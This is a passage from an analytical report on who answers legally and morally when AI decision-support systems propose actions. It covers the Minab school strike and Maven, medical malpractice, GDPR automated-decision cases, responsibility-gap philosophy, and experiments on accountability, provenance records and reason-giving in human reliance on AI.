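Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires everyone who plans or decides upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as customary law, which binds every state. The duty applies to both the analyst who nominates a building and the officer who approves the strike, and neither can pass it to Maven.

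What is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. A provenance record could support a defence of reasonable reliance if it showed that an officer had four minutes, saw a recently confirmed classification and received no warning. The record would badly damage that defence if it showed that the target was a fixed building, staff had days to prepare and nobody opened a current photograph.

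The school in Minab is closer to the second case. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that American doctrine excuses a good-faith belief that a target is lawful only if the belief is reasonable. It says that relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because unclassified satellite images showed that the building had become a school. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, Sarah Yager, the organisation's Washington director, also rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake".

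Individual reviewers have a reasonable defence because, as Semafor reported, the outdated information they saw gave them little reason to doubt the target. The command's defence is weaker because it could have ordered a comparison of old and new photographs.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must also assess the reliability of any AI system that shapes their intelligence. On this view, having a human make the decision isn't enough if an opaque or poorly tested system has filtered what she sees. This is a proposed reading of Article 57, not a settled rule. If courts accepted it, a commander would need the software's test results as well as the evidence about each target.

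### When does a mistake become a war crime?

Someone can fail to verify a target without committing a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object, and generally requires both intent and knowledge. The people who planned the Minab strike apparently meant to hit the building, but whether any of them knew it was a school is a harder question.

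Just Security concludes that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of this test if nobody in the chain knew. However, Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that the planners could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

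They disagree partly because they apply different standards. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute's general rule is stricter. Negligence alone is not enough under either standard.

*UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports a harsher conclusion, reached by a United Nations fact-finding mission in September 2026. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the advocacy outlet Antiwar.com, the mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had been meant for the neighbouring base. EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming a different crime, making a civilian object the object of an attack.

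The second crime seems to fit the reported facts better. An indiscriminate attack is one that the attacker doesn't or can't direct at a specific military target, but these precision missiles apparently hit the building the planners had chosen. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

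A record of what each officer saw would narrow this dispute considerably. Here are four entries that might appear in one:

| What the record shows before approval | What it suggests about the officer |
|---|---|
| She opened a note saying the building was now a school | She knew, or accepted a very serious risk |
| She dismissed a warning that the data was old | She knew the classification might be wrong, which is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge |
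| She saw "naval facility", a recent date and no warning | She made an honest mistake |
| She opened nothing | She probably didn't know, but may have been negligent |

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence, which partly prevents American officers from escaping punishment by not looking at the evidence. Prosecutors must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to prove that she meant to hit a school, so evidence that she never opened the file could help convict her. Just Security describes this as the most realistic route to individual accountability for Minab, although it covers only uniformed personnel and not, for example, a civilian contractor who configured the software.

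### Commanders and states

A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime without having ordered it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it investigated.

Under Article 28, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of a violation, so warnings that reached headquarters matter even if the commander never opened them. Just Security gives a stricter test, in which the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but Article 28 applies that test only to civilian superiors.

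This doctrine still depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If an officer honestly believed Maven's proposal, there may be no crime for her superior to answer for, however poor the unit's checks were. Under the HALO Act, the accountable commander would answer because of their position, even if no subordinate had committed a crime. The bill would not, however, make every mistaken strike a crime.

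State responsibility is simpler, because a state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Victims don't have to prove whether an analyst or Maven proposed the target, or which officer approved it. If American forces failed to verify the school, the United States owes reparations whether or not any individual committed a crime.

Victims may have a strong legal claim but no court to hear it, since sovereign immunity blocks most lawsuits against foreign states. The state also controls most of the evidence. According to Just Security, customary law and the Pentagon's own manual require an investigation of any credible allegation of a serious violation. But Lotz reports that American officials didn't respond to the UN mission's requests for information and meetings. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold their inquiry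 until after the November elections.

Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law can't give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack. One reason is that many of its tests depend on what the attackers knew, which outsiders can't see. A provenance record would help only if the state released it or gave it to an independent investigator.

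*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a longer history of American strikes. After a strike killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015, the American government called it a "tragic incident". It called a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians a "tragic mistake". An inquiry that focuses on whether Maven proposed the school could miss the failures these cases have in common.

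### Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers

A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care and injures a patient as a result. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in her field would have done in the same circumstances, including having the AI's proposal. She could be negligent for accepting a proposal that she should have recognised as dangerous, or for rejecting a correct one without a good reason.

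The doctor's hospital may be liable in two ways. As her employer, it usually answers for her negligence at work, though many American doctors are independent contractors, which complicates the claim. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying unsuitable software or failing to train its staff. If a hospital calculated its doctors' switch rates, found that they were accepting many wrong proposals and did nothing, those figures would be strong evidence against it.

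The manufacturer may be liable if the software was defective. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The patient needs to know which version of the software made the proposal and what data it used, both of which a provenance record includes.

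Lind's approval doesn't remove the manufacturer's liability under the directive. If a defect and someone else's act both caused the injury, the manufacturer is still fully liable to the patient, but may be able to recover part of the cost from the other party.

American law is less settled. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer of drugs or medical devices can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. A manufacturer could therefore argue that it had told Lind about the software's limitations and that she should have taken them into account.

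### What mock jurors thought

Jurors may judge a doctor more harshly because an AI disagreed with her. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 adults to imagine they were jurors in a malpractice case. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI.

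| Did the radiologist use AI? | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Yes, and the AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Yes, and the AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in every version of each case. When the AI had found the abnormality, support for the patient was 17 points higher than without AI in the brain bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case. The radiologist gained little protection when the AI made the same mistake, and the small differences from the version without AI could have been due to chance.

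Other groups also learned how often the AI made mistakes, which generally made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. If a system raises many false alarms, a radiologist has more reason to dismiss any one of its flags. A log that records the AI's flag but not the AI's error rate could therefore mislead a jury.

In a follow-up published in 2026, the researchers varied whether the radiologist read the scan without the AI first. All 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had found and the radiologist had missed. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. About 53% did when the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it. Fewer sided with the patient in the second case even though the radiologist had missed the bleed twice, presumably because participants thought that reading a scan twice was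 more careful.

In the double reading, as with a recorded initial judgement, the person makes a judgement before seeing the AI's result. To get the benefit in a real trial, the radiologist would have to prove that order, and an entry saved at the time of the first reading would be good evidence of it.

An earlier experiment suggests that jurors don't always favor doctors who reject an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, and the patient was harmed. Doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose faced less liability than those who rejected it. But rejecting advice to give an unusual dose didn't similarly reduce a doctor's liability.

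Together, these results may give doctors a reason to follow the machine when they disagree with it. A radiologist who recalls a healthy patient for a test will probably never be sued for it, whereas one who dismisses a correct alert may face a jury that knows about the alert. But the participants only read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case, and any of these could change the verdict.

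### When a score is itself the decision

Under data protection law, the organisation that originated a proposal may have to answer for it directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan.

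SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It gave a lender the score of an applicant known in court as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, but the company said the weights it gave to different factors were a trade secret and withheld them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

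In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the German court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, and the lender might not know enough about the scoring to explain it to the applicant.

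A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), strengthened applicants' right to an explanation. Companies must give them a meaningful account of the procedure and principles used to produce the result. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give those details to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

How often a lender follows a score can't by itself prove that the lender drew strongly on it, because staff may already have decided to refuse the same applicants after reading their bank statements. Judgements that staff recorded before seeing the score would help show whether they had. The Court of Justice didn't set a numerical threshold, so a national court would have to weigh this evidence.

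### A letter that no one decided to send

In Australia, the absence of a human judgement had the opposite effect in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and interest. After he spoke to a tax officer, the tax office sent him a letter offering to settle the debt, including interest, for a lump sum of A$839,115.43. He paid. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

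The officer had entered information into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the office had never made a decision to cancel the interest, because nobody had reached the conclusion that the letter expressed. In their view, a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly.

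The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He warned that the legal idea of a decision has to change as governments automate more of their work. Someone who receives an official letter can't see whether an officer thought about its contents. Under the majority's approach, a government could benefit from failing to supervise its own software.

The two courts applied different laws to different disputes, so their rulings don't contradict each other. But in Germany the finding that a score was an automated decision gave OQ additional rights, while in Australia the finding that no human had decided left Pintarich without the benefit of the letter. A provenance record might have helped Pintarich if it showed that the officer had chosen to cancel the interest, but it would have supported the tax office if it showed only that the template had inserted the sentence.

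The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK version of the GDPR. The article has been in force since February 2026 and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

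The same reforms allow organisations to automate more significant decisions than before, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Under this test, an official who approves a machine's proposal should be able to understand the case, consider relevant evidence and change the result. Clicking "approve" doesn't by itself show that she took part meaningfully. A log of her authority, the files she opened and her past overrides could help show that she did, though it would be weaker evidence if she had never overridden the machine in a thousand cases.

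### Responsibility without control

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that we hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can control it and roughly predict its behavior. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

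Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He argues that the programmer may have warned buyers that the weapon was unpredictable, that the commanding officer doesn't choose the weapon's targets, and that we can't meaningfully punish a machine. Since Sparrow believes that someone must answer for deaths in a just war, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

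A person approves every proposal that a decision support system makes, so a rule that the approver answers for the decision ensures that someone is legally responsible. But the rule can be unfair. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name, and no way to check why the software chose it, may have legal responsibility without much knowledge or control.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can unfairly absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, whereas the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public accounts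 concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

A later case shows why it is hard to separate the operator's fault from the system's. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly. Prosecutors found no basis to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, which Uber had designed so that she had to watch a machine for hours and intervene within seconds.

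Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a related point about government offices. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and later found it harder to notice even obvious errors. An employer that chooses such a system to save time shares responsibility for the lapses in attention that follow.

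Several philosophers reply that the gap is smaller than Matthias and Sparrow thought. Nyholm (2018) compares people and automated systems to a team in which the people set the goals, supervise the machine and can change it. On this view, the people are responsible in proportion to their roles, even for actions they didn't predict. In Lind's hospital, the responsible people would include the managers who bought the software and decided how many cases each doctor must review. No formula, including Douer and Meyer's score for the human share of an outcome, can convert those roles into percentages of blame.

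Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. One objection is that volunteering for punishment doesn't give the officer more control over the weapon. The proposal is more useful before deployment, because an officer who will have to answer for the weapon has good reason to demand thorough tests or refuse to use it.

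Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps, including one in who deserves blame and another in who can explain a decision to the public. A provenance record could help a lot in explaining the decision, but it can't make anyone blameworthy if everyone behaved reasonably and nobody expected the harm.

### "A human made that final call"

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about Claude's possible role in the Minab school airstrike. He said that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, but he thought the strike hadn't violated the company's policies because "a human made that final call, not Claude" (Amnesty International USA, *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed*, 2026).

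This argument is reasonable as a statement about Anthropic's policy. The company refuses to let customers use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and a strike that an officer approves isn't fully autonomous. Central Command also had the intelligence, the legal duty to verify the target and the power to stop the attack. Anthropic had none of these, so it would be wrong to treat the company as if it had approved the strike.

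The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) argues that Amodei couldn't know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he didn't know how it had used Claude. This goes slightly too far, because he could infer from the normal targeting procedure that an officer had approved the strike. But he couldn't infer that the officer had examined the evidence or could realistically have reached a different conclusion.

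The argument also doesn't settle who originated the target. Bloomberg's sources pointed to Maven, but their account, as EconoTimes relays it, doesn't show that the recommendation came from Claude rather than another part of Maven.

Amnesty International USA accuses Amodei of shifting the blame to an unnamed human. The accusation has some force because a supplier can foresee that busy people will rely too much on its product. The supplier can test for this, warn its customers and require them to keep logs of how they used the product's proposals. If a medical software company sold a defective product in Europe, it couldn't defeat a patient's claim merely by showing that a doctor had approved the treatment. There is no obvious moral reason to give a military supplier a complete defence that a medical supplier lacks, even if the law does.

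### A name on every decision

In *Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 paper on the control of advanced AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose naming a person for every consequential decision. They mainly address the companies that build AI, but they also want hospitals, governments and armed forces to keep similar records.

The proposed record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and what happened afterwards. Staff would have to record the decision before acting on it. The challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on the decision going ahead. The public summary would omit the challenger's name so that junior staff could object safely. Armed forces could classify a record's contents but not its existence.

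The proposal improves on a simple approval log by preserving warnings. If an analyst had told a commander that the Minab data was out of date, the record would include the warning, the commander's response and the name of anyone who overruled the analyst. The organisation couldn't later claim that nobody had known. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, so that a careful person isn't punished for bad luck. The mock-juror experiments suggest that reviewers will find this difficult when the record includes a correct warning from an AI.

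The paper also distinguishes answerability, which means having to explain a decision, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction, a change in the institution or a punishment. The paper calls the recorded name "decoration" if nothing can follow from the record.

The greatest danger is that the organisation will record the wrong name. Lind's name is already on every order she approves, so a hospital could claim to satisfy the proposal without changing anything. After an accident, investigators would find one doctor's name and might never ask who had bought the software or set her workload. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, saying that the named person must be senior enough for the name to matter and that the purpose is not to make one person responsible for a whole institution's failure.

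When decisions are frequent, it is hard to choose how senior the person named as responsible should be. A general could put their name to all of the Iran campaign's 340 or so daily targets but couldn't examine each one, while the captain who did examine a target might have had no power to slow the campaign down. The record needs to name both to show who checked the evidence and who made proper checks impossible.

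It would be better to attach each person's name to the decision that person made. The captain would answer for approving the target. Someone else would answer for allowing Maven to use old database entries, and the general would answer for requiring 340 targets a day with the available staff. In Lind's hospital, the manager who gave each doctor 40 seconds a case would have an entry alongside Lind's approval. The manager's decision might be months old by the time a patient is hurt, so the order's record needs a link to it.

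Fuller records can still hurt operators. Cigna's time logs let managers pressure slow doctors, and an alert in a radiologist's log can help persuade a jury that she was negligent. But withholding the fuller record wouldn't protect Lind, because the ordinary log already names her. If she had told her manager that 40 seconds was too short, she would want that complaint in the record.

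## Does keeping a record change what operators accept?

Dr Lind might treat the system's proposals differently if she knew the hospital kept a provenance record of her decisions. Nobody appears to have tested a full provenance record, but researchers have tested most of its parts separately. People accept fewer of an AI's proposals when someone will review how often they followed it, but they don't get better at choosing which ones to accept. Asking people for their reasons had better results in one experiment with students.

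A record could affect Lind in four ways:

| What the record adds | What Lind would notice | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | She has to answer for the result | Several experiments, mostly with students in simulators |
| Her use of the AI | A manager can see how often she switched to its answer | Two randomised experiments by one economist |
| Her reasons | She has to explain her choice in writing | Randomised experiments with students and with doctors |
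| The option's origin | The screen shows who or what proposed it, and on what evidence | A few interfaces that show an AI's sources, but no record of who proposed what |

A hospital that introduced all four at once couldn't tell which of them had changed her behaviour, and their effects might cancel out.

### Holding operators accountable

Research on accountability and automation bias began with flight simulators in the 1990s. In one of these simulations, students knew that their gauges were always right and that an automated aid was sometimes wrong. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, according to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*.

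Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people in a simulated cockpit were significantly less prone to automation bias if they thought they were accountable for their accuracy or performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) similarly found that participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A hospital that holds Lind accountable for how many patients she sees would put a different kind of pressure on her.

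Professional pilots responded differently. When members of the same research group tested them in a simulator, imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying, so another reminder may add little. The same could be true of Lind, whose name is on every order.

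The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. An operator who is asked afterwards what she checked may therefore give a sincere but wrong answer, even if she took her responsibility seriously.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat-identification task in which 52 undergraduates used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable. The result is encouraging for military use because accountability seems to have helped most when the aid was poor. But 52 students are not many for a study of four combinations of reliability and accountability.

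Feeling responsible doesn't always lead people to check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with help from an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

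One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check the dashboard's assessments. A third read that data protection law made participants responsible for verifying the assessments, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

Participants in the third group felt more responsible than those given basic instructions (3.50 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't check more. The warning about errors did increase checking, and people who opened more of the detailed pages generally chose better applicants. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from responsibility. Still, a hospital would probably do better to tell Lind which mistakes its system makes than to remind her on every screen that the decision is hers.

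Accountability may also work best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks, according to a review cited in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019). If Lind knows that the head of her department is enthusiastic about the AI, she may just accept its advice.

Wilkins's own experiment came close to testing the effect of being recorded. Of 40 people playing a simulation game with an automated partner, half expected to be recorded and interviewed afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores. But the experiment can't separate the effects of recording and interviewing, and players weren't deciding whether to accept a proposal.

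### When someone reviews their AI use

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested how people behave when they expect someone to see how often they followed an AI. In the experiment, 220 participants living in the United States each classified 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", and then saw the AI's answer. If it differed from theirs, they could keep their own answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

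Every participant also had to join a video call of a minute or two at the end to hear whether they had won a $5 bonus. The bonus depended only on whether their final answer was correct in one randomly chosen round. Half of the participants knew that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that with the average. The review could not affect their pay, and participants used an anonymous ID on the call.

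| | No review | AI use reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched to the AI when it disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

AI use fell by 4.5 percentage points and accuracy by 2.7. The difference in first answers was small enough to be due to chance. For every 100 additional times participants kept their own answer, they gave about 60 fewer correct answers (2.7 divided by 4.5). Even without a review, they would have done better by always following the AI, with an accuracy of about 85%.

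Participants seem to have found the prospect of a review unpleasant. In the reviewed group, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group, and 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55. Some in the reviewed group may have known they were turning down good advice.

In an exploratory analysis, the review reduced AI use among participants from ethnic minorities but not among white participants. If real, this difference would be a serious problem for an employer that monitored its staff. However, each group included only about 40 minority participants, and the effects in Almog's larger experiment were consistent across demographic groups.

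For that experiment, Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to do the same task with more at stake. A human resources specialist would score the workers, and high scorers had a better chance of a second job at double the pay. For one group, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. For another, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate with the AI's help.

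When the specialist could see their AI use, workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at deciding when to switch. The effect was no smaller in a third group, who knew that the specialist had also received assurances about every worker's strong record.

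Almog explains the fall with a simple rule. Suppose κ is the probability that the AI is right, and p is the worker's confidence in her own answer. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to penalise switching, she should switch only when:

p ≤ κ − λ

Here λ is the penalty for one switch, as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer. Rehired workers later scored one another's profiles, and on average they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, so λ is about one third. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, a worker who expected this penalty would switch only if she were less than about 52% sure of her own answer. If she were between 52% and 85% sure, she would keep her answer even though the AI's was more likely to be right.

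The rehired workers' bonus depended on their partner's accuracy, so they had no financial reason to impose such a penalty. Their fear of looking bad for using the AI therefore had some basis in how they judged others. In a separate part of the experiment, workers chose a quality for the employer to emphasise in public feedback. When they expected the feedback to disclose their AI use, more than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement.

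These experiments are the closest to a trial of a provenance record, but they varied who would see the record, not whether one existed. The software stored each participant's initial judgement, the AI's answer and the final choice in every group, so the fall in AI use came from who participants expected to see the record. A hospital might avoid this fall by using individual switch rates for research and for investigations after patients are harmed, and withholding them from managers who decide promotions.

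The specialist in the Upwork experiment also saw only the total number of switches. A fuller record could show that a worker had switched 15 times and been right 13 of those times, which might look like good judgement rather than a lack of confidence. Nobody has tested whether workers would fear that report less.

Both the accountability experiments and the reviews seem to have made people rely less on the machine. This helped in the simulated cockpit because the gauges were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes. Almog's participants had only a blurred picture to check, and spending more time on it helped little. Closer scrutiny may help Lind make a better decision if she can look up an allergy in the chart, but if she has nothing more to consult, it may only make her trust her own judgement over the machine's when hers is worse.

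### Asking for a reason

Giving a reason for a decision takes more effort than clicking a button, and people may notice a flaw in a proposal while trying to justify it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short research proposal. The researchers then had a language model suggest eight revisions, with instructions to make four sound and four flawed. The flawed revisions cited an invented theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure.

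One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision, including acceptances.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |

The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could have been due to chance, but the fall for flawed ones was too large for that. The students became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to take it. The averages imply that d′, the measure of discrimination that Berger and colleagues use, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3.

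Making students decide on each suggestion separately, without giving reasons, seems to have had little effect. In that group, 31% accepted all eight suggestions. A third group could accept all eight at once, and 32% did. In the group that gave reasons, 16% accepted all eight. If a hospital makes Lind click through three confirmation boxes, the extra clicks may therefore not prompt any more thought.

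Many of the reasons were shallow. Students justified flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", or repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't fit their argument, so they might have accepted an equally false theory that agreed with them. A hospital that counted only decisions would give those 18 full credit, although their reasons show they had missed that the theory was invented.

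Tao and colleagues can't tell whether writing the reasons helped or whether students just spent longer on their decisions. The request for reasons may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although general suspicion would probably have made them reject more sound suggestions too. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a good system would produce, and nobody graded the exercise, so the students had nothing to lose. We don't know whether people would still write useful reasons after a thousand proposals, nearly all of them correct.

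Reflective questions may work in a similar way. *Engaging with AI (2025)*, which compared several ways of supporting people who use AI advice, reports that such questions prompted people to think more critically about the AI's reasoning. But it reports that a different feature, a display of the AI's confidence, helped people follow correct advice and rely less on incorrect advice. Unlike a blank box, a question such as "Which test result would rule this diagnosis out?" would at least give a doctor something specific to check.

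The best evidence on written reasons in real clinics comes from a trial on antibiotic prescribing rather than AI. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months, aiming to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that the drugs don't help. In some practices, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's chart. If she left the box empty, a note that she had given no justification appeared instead. If she cancelled the order, she didn't have to give a justification and no note appeared.

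Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices that required a justification, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. After allowing for the decline in the control practices, the researchers estimated the benefit at seven percentage points. The benefit did not last, and a year after the prompts stopped, the rate had risen to about 10%, close to the control group's 12%.

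That trial combined two of the four parts of a record, because doctors had to give a reason and other people could read it in the chart. It shows that such a requirement can change what experienced doctors do with real patients, and for longer than a laboratory session. But the software flagged the doctors' own choices, so the trial can't show whether Lind would become better at judging an AI's choices.

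### Reasons for overrides only

The antibiotic prompt was designed to make only one choice harder, the one that medical guidelines already discouraged. Many AI systems, like the one in the Shenzhen ward, require a reason only from people who disagree with the system, even though the system may be wrong.

Under Almog's rule, a penalty for switching to the AI's answer leads an operator to keep her own too often, while a penalty for overriding the AI leads her to accept its answer too often. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, and Lind dislikes typing a reason for an override as much as a 10-percentage-point increase in her chance of being wrong. She would then accept the AI's proposal unless she were more than 95% sure of her own answer. More broadly, *When Thinking Pays Off (2025)* attributes over-reliance partly to incentives built into the usual design of AI-assisted decisions, rather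 than only to faults in the people who use the AI.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) tested the effect of requiring extra work for only one of two possible answers. The 2,784 online participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions, and marked each one as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

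People who had to type a correction reported fewer errors. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

One difficult table may explain part of this result. The AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants got it right. Anything that discouraged people from reporting errors would have improved their score on that table. In a hospital, accepting a wrong proposal could be much more harmful than rejecting a good one. If Lind rejects a good proposal, she may waste a few minutes on an unnecessary check, but if she accepts a wrong one, her patient may get the wrong drug.

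Participants' attitudes mattered more than the extra typing. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues also found that participants were about as accurate whether the first three figures they saw were wrong or correct, so a few early mistakes may not make people more careful.

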